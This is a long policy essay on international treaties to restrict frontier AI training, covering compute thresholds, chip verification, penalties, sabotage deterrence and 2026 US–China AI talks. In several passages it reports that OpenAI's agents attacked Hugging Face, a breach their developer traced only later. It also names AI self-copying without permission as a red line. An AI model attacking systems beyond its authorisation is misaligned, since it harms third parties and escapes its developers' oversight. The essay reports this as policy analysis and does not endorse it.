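A state could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its registered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with measures up to military force. These terms are much stricter than the NPT's, which require three months' notice and no surrender of equipment. They might be enough to restrain a small country. But if the United States or China wanted to leave, the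 other would be the only remaining council member, and the exit article does not explain how it could make the departing country give up its chips.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year. A fixed compute threshold therefore permits more capable models every year.

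Suppose that a model needs 10^26 operations to train today, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft. With the requirement falling threefold each year, an equally capable model would need 10^26/3^t operations after t years. The requirement would reach the limit of 10^24 when 3^t = 100, so developers could legally train the model that the treaty was meant to prevent after ln 100/ln 3, or about 4.2, years.

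The technical body could compensate by lowering the threshold, but it would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep the same limit on capability. After 4.2 years, the ban would start at 10^22 operations. The limit on unregistered chips would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about a sixth of one. That is roughly the power of a high-end gaming card, so inspectors would have to monitor people's homes.

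This is the main reason for restricting research. If restrictions slowed progress, the threshold would last much longer:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a legal run matches today's 10^26 model | Threshold needed after 10 years to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| 1.7 times | 8.7 | 5.0 × 10^21 |
| 1.2 times | 25 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

These figures assume smooth progress, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture used in most language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. But some improvements may work only in large training runs, in which case the ban itself would slow the erosion.

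The voting rules make the problem worse because consensus lets either the United States or China block the tighter limits that better algorithms would require, though it also protects the treaty from a government that wants looser limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Lighter designs

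States could start with a framework convention, which sets general aims and a procedure for adding specific limits in later protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to cooperate in protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that damaged it. If the protocol's parties cannot reach consensus, they can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. This requires a two-thirds majority overall and majorities among both developing and developed countries. The new limits also bind parties that voted against them.

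A protocol on AI training could use the same rule, so that no single country could block a lower threshold. But the United States and China would be reluctant to accept limits that others could tighten against their wishes. Negotiations might also end with a framework agreement and no binding limits. The 1992 climate convention led to binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol five years later, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

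Scher and colleagues describe a similar path to their own agreement. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then notify each other before large training runs and share confidential information about their most important systems every year. Limits would come later. This sequence resembles the history of nuclear test bans. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, and a 1974 treaty capped their size.

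Red lines are bans on particular uses or behaviours, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission. A few already exist. In 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which scientists and former politicians launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on a wider set by the end of 2026.

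More efficient algorithms do not weaken a red line, because the line does not depend on how much computing power a model needed. But a developer may not discover that a system can cross the line until after training it. OpenAI, for example, learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only afterwards. A treaty that banned autonomous attacks on other people's computers would have to specify whether an accident like this was a violation and who had to prevent it. Outside evaluators would also need to agree on tests, or each government would interpret the line in its own favour.

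A conditional pause can start now and end when developers meet agreed conditions. An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that the letter has more than 133,000 signatories and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. The two companion bills in Congress would also lift their halt once a federal review process existed.

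Alternatively, a treaty could let development continue unrestricted until tests detected a dangerous capability, and then require every party to stop. This fits Bostrom's argument that safety researchers learn fastest once they have the system itself. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors also have to control how people run it, which is harder than preventing its training. An AI that could automate AI research might help its owners get around every other limit.

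| Design | What it limits | Who changes the limits | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training, chips and research | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Erode the threshold unless research slows or the limit falls |
| Framework convention with protocols | Little at first, then whatever the protocols cover | The parties, by consensus or majority | Erode any compute limit while negotiations continue |
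| Red lines | Particular uses and behaviours | The parties, with advice from evaluators | Do not move the line, but let more developers cross it |
| Conditional pause | All covered development during the pause | Whoever judges whether the conditions are met | May bring the danger sooner or leave it outside a compute limit |

An early treaty could combine several of these. States could adopt a few red lines and start reporting large training runs immediately, while negotiating a pause with a trigger agreed in advance. They would already have a forum and some experience of each other's compliance when they had to decide whether to stop. This approach would fail if dangerous capabilities arrived before negotiations finished, which is why MIRI wants to stop much earlier.

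### The case against treaty limits

The most direct objection to a long halt is that people would die during it whom superintelligence might have saved. At the death rate Bostrom uses in his paper on timing, about 620 million people, or 7.6 per cent of the world's population, would die during a ten-year halt. If superintelligence would have saved them all, and only people now alive count, the halt would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by more than about 7.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If superintelligence would have saved only half of them, the threshold would be 3.8 points.

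Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades, which would have to reduce the risk by much more to be justified on this standard. They reply that existing models and research on particular applications would continue to bring benefits, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Their own estimate of the danger is far higher, and people who share it will readily accept a long halt, as will many who give weight to future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 per cent, and who counts only people now alive, could reasonably refuse even the ten-year halt.

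A more practical problem is that the treaty could become obsolete. The planners of 1946 relied on denatured fuel, which turned out not to exist. A treaty that limits computing power depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of it. A different approach to AI might not, and newer models already improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover. MIRI proposes restricting research and letting the technical body revise the rules. But a small group with ordinary computers might work on a new approach, and Scher and colleagues admit that governments would have trouble detecting it.

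Delay has also weakened the draft's treatment of existing models. Its commentary assumes that people could safely keep running the models of August 2025 because those models could do little to help create superintelligence. A treaty signed in late 2026 would also let people keep running GPT-6 Astra, despite its "Critical" rating for cyber capability. Negotiators would have to decide whether to restrict the use of such models as well as the training of new ones.

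Finally, critics argue that a treaty would let states that refused to sign take the lead. Scher and colleagues agree that this would happen if only a few countries joined. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

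They reply that the United States and China together could hold back almost everyone else. Members could use the narrow chip supply chain to deny outsiders the hardware for a large training run. This argument is persuasive for countries without a chip industry, at least while frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips. It does not address cheating by the United States or China, which would keep their data centres under MIRI's plan. Either could break the agreement and quickly resume large-scale training, leaving the other little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give the other more time, perhaps a decade or more, but the world would also lose the AI services that run on them.

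## Checking compliance and answering violations

Under a treaty like MIRI's, the United States and China would each keep large data centres that could be used to break the agreement. Neither would trust the treaty for long without verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. They would also need a way to stop violations.

### Why large-scale AI leaves traces

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few companies can make these chips, so a few sets of sales records cover most of the supply. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to Scher and colleagues, and satellites can photograph the transmission lines that feed it.

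All this evidence concerns how a model is made. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that others can copy a trained model's weights undetectably. His paper was one of the first detailed designs for checking training runs, and later reports build on it.

The size of a training run is

operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100, at 40 per cent utilisation. Sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and need 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to reach 10^24, the level at which MIRI's ban begins. (MIRI's own figure of two years assumes a faster, less precise number format and slightly higher utilisation.) With 100,000 chips the same run takes 25,000 seconds, or about seven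 hours.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the power figures below are scaled down from that estimate.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | 21 kW |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 1.3 MW |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 13 MW |
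| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 130 MW |

Inspectors have years to find a few dozen hidden chips, because so few chips would take that long to break the limit. A large data centre is easy to find but can be used to break the limit overnight. Monthly inspections could miss an entire run at any site with more than about 1,000 chips, so inspectors need a continuous record of what the chips did at declared sites. Elsewhere, they need to notice missing chips before thousands of them end up in one place.

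The checks also have to be precise, because a run of 10^24 operations uses less than a thousandth of what 100,000 chips can do in a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of the available methods, deals only with computing on the scale of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times MIRI's limit. The study's methods are therefore better suited to a treaty with a higher limit.

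### Six sources of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | How intrusive it is | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Who owns the chips and where they are | Moderately: reveals purchases and sites | Sales records exist, but no international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Very: foreigners enter sensitive sites | Familiar from nuclear treaties, unused for AI |
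| Energy and satellite data | Where large sites are | Slightly: works from a distance | In use, but inconclusive alone |
| Records of computation | What the chips were used for | Very, unless technology protects secrets | Designs and small pilots |
| On-chip mechanisms | What each chip ran, or where it is | Very: may also let outsiders disable chips | Some features exist, but not securely enough |
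| Reports from staff | Violations that employees know about | Moderately: exposes staff and some secrets | Available quickly, with uncertain results |

Inspectors could compare a chip register, like the one in MIRI's draft, with manufacturers' sales records. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. For new chips, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples from manufacture to destruction. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If inspectors could not account for 1 per cent of those, the missing 40,000 or so could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 17 hours.

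Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. If 1 per cent of the chips on the list were missing, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one gap, however large the site. Inspectors could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. But a nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical trace that distinguishes them, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

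Satellites can identify large data centres by their size, power lines and waste heat. Intelligence agencies can do this today without anyone's consent. However, a data centre may be running climate simulations or financial models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish these from AI training. Such evidence also can't establish how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly, though inspectors who could also re-run the declared work did much better.

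### Finding out what the chips computed

In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask for the transcript that matches each saved copy. The inspectors and the developer then repeat part of the training under secure conditions to check whether it would have produced that copy. If the developer had trained a banned model, the chips would have saved copies that no transcript of permitted training could produce.

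Some older chips lack the security features this design needs, so newer proposals put the recording equipment outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would log the data passing in and out of a cluster. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, the owner keeps the data and the inspecting state receives only hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. Later the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer that reports only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the work was permitted. The goal is equipment that costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors and that engineers could install within months.

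Nobody has run such a system at the scale of a frontier data centre. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. It adds that another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish the results, including the failures. These are the firms' own accounts, but publishing failures is the right way to earn a rival government's trust.

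With on-chip mechanisms, the chip itself would produce the evidence. "Secure boot" allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could then log every job. "Confidential computing" lets a chip prove that a result came from an agreed program without revealing the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. A stricter version would stop a chip from working unless it regularly received a new licence.

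These features could give the most exact evidence, since other methods must infer from outside what a chip is doing, but the features are also the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone, and a Chinese inspector would have to trust American-designed chips. Makers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

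Checking a chip's location is simpler. The chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says chipmakers could add this check through a software update. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported American chips, passed a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously in March 2026. The check can reveal smuggling but not what a chip computes.

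### People who know

Large AI projects employ many people who might report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a banned project, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^287, or 94 per cent. For a project with 20 people, it is 18 per cent. AI is taking over more of the engineering, so future projects may have fewer staff who could report a violation.

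Baker and colleagues propose giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors and perhaps financial rewards. They also suggest interviews, in which people might accidentally reveal a violation, and ordinary espionage. All of this could start quickly because it needs no new technology. It is unclear how well it would work in a country that punishes informers severely, and the calculation's assumption of independence is least realistic there, since one threat can silence everybody.

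Reports from staff also protect the technical methods, because tampering with chips or records would require help from people who could report it. But extra layers do not make up for a gap in one of them, because a cheat will pick the route with the lowest risk of discovery. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false records but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, the chance of catching a determined cheat is about 40 per cent.

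Experts are cautiously optimistic about verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought states could verify compliance with rules about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. More than a year later, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote that the mechanisms still varied in maturity and needed research and testing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could delay inspections longer than the engineering does.

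### What the checks would miss

Every method here works worse as the computing becomes smaller or more widely spread. Shavit deliberately accepted this limit, because enforcing rules on small-scale training would mean policing people's personal computers. Technical progress makes the limit more serious each year. If the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the power needed falls 4.8-fold a year. A training run that draws 130 megawatts today would need only about 1.2 megawatts after three years. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent any particular capability indefinitely, but it can delay the capability while others prepare defences.

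The other limit is the secrecy of legitimate work. Companies have trade secrets, and armed forces will not want a rival's inspectors near their computers. Lawfare describes privacy-preserving computation as a possible solution. It lets one party run an agreed program on its own data and prove the result without showing the data. This may satisfy companies, but governments may still prefer to exempt their military sites. The 1963 test-ban treaty similarly exempted underground tests, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* urges designers of AI limits to study that precedent. An AI treaty that exempted military data centres would not cover the projects that rivals fear most.

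### From an alarm to an accusation

A mismatch in the records might be a violation, a software bug or a faulty chip. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at roughly 500. If inspectors checked 500 sites every month and 0.5 per cent of the checks raised a false alarm, there would be 30 false alarms a year. If one real violation happened every five years and inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching it, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Governments would soon destroy the treaty if they treated every alarm as cheating, but if they dismissed them all, a cheat could easily pass off a real violation as a false alarm.

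The parties need to agree in advance on how to investigate. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned and partial penalties. If the violator is a company, reporting duties can help show whether its government was involved. A government that reports the company is less likely to be an accomplice than one that failed to report what it should have seen.

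### Penalties

Cheating is unattractive if the probability of getting caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, deterring a violation worth $100 billion takes a penalty above $250 billion. If a state believes that superintelligence would let it dominate everyone else, any ordinary penalty may be too small, so enforcement has to interrupt the project as well as punish it.

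Suspending chip supplies does some of both, but slowly. A country with 100,000 working chips could still perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in the year after the last delivery. The suspension would matter more over several years, as rivals bought newer chips. Its effects would also vary widely between countries. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's, yet finds Chinese models only about six months behind. This suggests that China has much to gain from foreign chips, but also that a country can stay close to the frontier with far fewer of them.

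Losing market access hurts companies that earn money abroad but has little effect on a secret military project. Wider sanctions can hurt a whole economy, but they also hurt those who impose them, and members may stop enforcing them after a few years. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would threaten to throttle trade earlier, to bring China into a mutual agreement. He expects Beijing to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the threat would have to come with acceptable terms.

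If the United States or China cheats, the most credible response may be for the other to resume its own development. This requires no vote and is easy to do, but it restarts the race, and it removes the cheater's advantage only if the cheating is detected early enough for the other side to catch up. The UN Security Council, which handles nuclear violations referred by the IAEA, could not punish either country because both have a veto. The remaining option is force, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

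### North Korea

North Korea shows that detecting a violation achieves little when nobody can agree on a response. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, the inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites in 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect.

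A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day's notice. It argued that it had already given the rest of the required three months' notice in 1993. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after the first nuclear test, in October 2006. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017, despite increasingly severe sanctions.

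The inspectors did their job, and the world had more than 13 years' warning. But no available penalty would have stopped North Korea's programme without unacceptable risks. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and an American attack might have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul. Rewards did secure a freeze that held back plutonium production for about eight years, which threats had not achieved.

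An AI treaty might allow far less time to respond to a violation, since a large data centre can complete a prohibited training run within days. Its members would have to agree on the first penalties before any violation and apply them without a new vote. Because most countries cannot make advanced AI chips, suppliers could limit how many a state owned before it decided to cheat. The governments that faced North Korea lacked this advantage because the country could produce its own plutonium.

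### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also stop each other's projects without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The threatened state would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. Every state can foresee this, so each should be deterred from trying. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The attacks might begin with covert sabotage and proceed to open cyberattacks, with physical strikes on data centres as a last resort.

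A threat of sabotage is credible only if carrying it out would be worthwhile. Let L be the expected loss from allowing the rival's project to continue, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, and c the expected loss from carrying out the sabotage, including from retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if sL is greater than c. If L is 30 and c is 10, it must have more than a one-in-three chance of success.

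Critics can dispute each of these quantities. The attacker may not know that L is high, because a project on the verge of superintelligence could look like any other large data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a stable standoff would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. Supporters can reply that satellites and spies already find the largest sites, and that inspections would help further. But knowing where a data centre is doesn't reveal how close its researchers are to superintelligence, and a government that is unsure may attack too early or too late.

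A developer who fears sabotage will protect its networks, which lowers s. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain. In the example, if the harm to the attacker from a missile strike on a nuclear power is 40 instead of 10, even certain success would not justify the strike. The developer might then assume the threat is a bluff and continue, while a rival that put L at 50 would fire. The paper calls this dangerously unstable. It still argues for deterrence over racing, because deterrence makes both sides slow down.

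States have sabotaged nuclear programmes they feared, which supports the prediction that they would attack AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But North Korea built its bomb anyway, and none of the targets, except possibly North Korea, had nuclear weapons when the sabotage began. The United States and China, by contrast, could each destroy the other's cities in response to an attack.

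AI also creates a new risk that a government will mistake an accident for an attack. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If agents from an American laboratory accidentally broke into a Chinese one, Beijing could easily take it for the start of a sabotage campaign. A hotline and an agreed way to investigate such incidents would reduce this danger.

Defenders of MAIM can answer many of these objections by pointing out that rejecting the doctrine would not remove the threat of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that such a standoff may be the default, so governments might do better to manage it, for instance by stating which projects they would attack and building data centres far from cities. This is a persuasive reason to prepare for sabotage but a weaker reason to rely on it, because a state making threats from outside cannot easily distinguish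 a careful project from a reckless one, or tell a developer what it may safely build. States could answer those questions only by negotiating rules and letting each other check compliance.

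## Choosing a forum and reaching agreement

Governments can negotiate AI rules between the two leading states, in a coalition of willing countries, or at the United Nations. They tried all three in 2026. By December they had produced many declarations and an agreement between the United States and China to set up an emergency line, which was not yet working in mid-November.

### Three routes

| Route | Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Binding force |
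|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | The United States and China | Weeks or months if both leaders want a deal | Low among states left out | Whatever the two put in writing, though either can walk away |
| Coalition | States, and sometimes companies, that choose to join | Months | Grows with membership | Usually political, but members can set conditions for their own markets |
| Universal | All 193 UN members | Years | High | Weak until states ratify a treaty |

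A limit on frontier development accepted by both the United States and China would cover most of the world's leading developers, and two governments can settle terms faster than the UN's 193 members. But every other country shares the danger, and states that had no say in a deal have less reason to help enforce it, for instance by turning away developers that try to relocate to escape it. The UN would give those states a say, but General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

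Governments can combine these routes. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968. The two rivals had first agreed on the terms that only they could settle, and the other states then gained enough in return to join. Even so, more than two and a half years passed between the identical drafts and the treaty's entry into force.

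### The US–China dialogue

The AI talks between Washington and Beijing grew out of their trade talks, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both. When Bessent spoke about AI guardrails in May, he treated the two sides as unequal. He doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead, and said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the talks and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

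On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Five days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

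In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and China's Commerce Ministry had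 threatened countermeasures over the chip rules that week (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue session due by the end of the month.

### The incident channel

The channel had "yet to become operational" when VOA (2026) summarised a Reuters report on 16 November. Until then the two sides had relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Without confirmation from either government that it has opened, the channel is best regarded as agreed but not working.

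Seven weeks is not a long delay, given that Washington and Moscow opened their Cold War hotline ten weeks after agreeing to it on 20 June 1963. However, their written memorandum specified the cable route, the equipment at each end and a backup radio link. The announcement of the US–China channel left out more basic details, since Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

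Officials could fill this gap with an agreement like the one of 1971, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Covering unexplained incidents would be useful for AI because their cause may not be clear at first. OpenAI, for example, took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If governments had to report only incidents whose cause they knew, a warning might come after the other side had blamed someone. Requiring them to report suspicions would bring earlier warnings, but it would also produce more false alarms and oblige a government to admit that it had lost track of a system.

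Governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. The mandatory reporting that the US task force is considering would therefore help the international channel as well as domestic regulators.

Finally, a channel is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials could reduce this risk by having technical staff run the AI channel at all hours and letting them reply without a minister's permission.

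### Why the two governments describe it differently

The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both countries agreed to use that term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese government has neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Its foreign ministry said only that China respects the American choice of words. Beijing's list of summit results refers to a China–US artificial intelligence dialogue (香港中通社's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026)). By saying it respects the term, China avoided a quarrel with Trump without appearing to follow his domestic rebranding.

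The governments also disagree about where the dialogue belongs. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry places it under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations and says the first session took place during the September trade talks. This probably suits Beijing because it keeps AI safety close to the chip controls that Beijing wants Washington to relax. Washington has tried to keep those subjects apart.

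A third difference is the dialogue's purpose. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for ensuring that AI benefits everyone, and said the UN should have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science official, rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. Beijing can therefore present the talks as a step towards global rules, while Washington presents them as a substitute for such rules.

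This ambiguity made the talks easier to start, but a binding text would have to define both "SI" and "incident".

### An unwritten understanding on military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but his descriptions varied. In one, humans would always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version would let a machine decide alone on smaller operations, including an attack by a single drone.

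VOA later reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin did issue a joint written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). The 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden on human control of nuclear weapons also appeared in the White House's written account.

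"Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a machine's list of 100 targets in ten minutes is still involved, with six seconds for each target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits set out which decisions humans must make. He added that there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or escalate a war. Drawing up a joint list of such scenarios would be a modest task for the dialogue and would require both sides to say what they mean by "major".

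Neither government can hold the other to an oral understanding that only one of them has described in detail. Bessent's account may still be accurate, and an oral understanding between leaders can guide their officials.

### Coalitions from Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration with the European Union, acknowledging the "need for international action" (Business Recorder). On the last day, a smaller group of Western governments and companies agreed to a testing regime for new frontier models, according to The New Nation's *UN chief leads calls for ‘united’ response to AI threats*. China had signed the general statement but was not part of this practical arrangement among allies.

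At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The series then turned towards investment and access to the technology. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The 2026 meeting, in New Delhi, was the first in the global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there that a "handful of countries" could not decide AI's future (UN India (2026)). The summits had become more inclusive, but their most concrete achievements on safety, published company frameworks and state institutes that test models, still came from the first two. Companies could later rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did.

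Two newer coalitions focus more on control. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway called for binding government oversight of frontier models instead of corporate self-regulation. The United States and China were not among them. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

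President Macron's Paris Call for AI Security includes companies. Macron said in a video message, reported by dpa-AFX, that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by 23 November. He also argued that market access should depend on accepting its principles.

That proposal could give a coalition real power over developers without Washington's consent, because any developer that wants European customers would have to comply, wherever it was based. The European Union already has the legal powers for much of this. Other signatories would have to pass laws, and they would need a common way to judge whether a company had accepted the principles in practice. Like the AI Act, the proposal would do little about a dangerous model that its developer never sells.

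Small countries could gain from acting together. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company might rather leave its market than meet an unusual demand. Leaving 30 countries that made the same demand would be harder.

### The United Nations

All 193 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue. The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than governments could understand, test or regulate them, and that the research needed to write good rules was lagging (Stanciuc, 2026, *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*).

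The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. It attracted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker. Guterres announced initiatives including a child-safety pledge, a fund for AI and a network to help countries build expertise (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*), but none of these limits frontier development.

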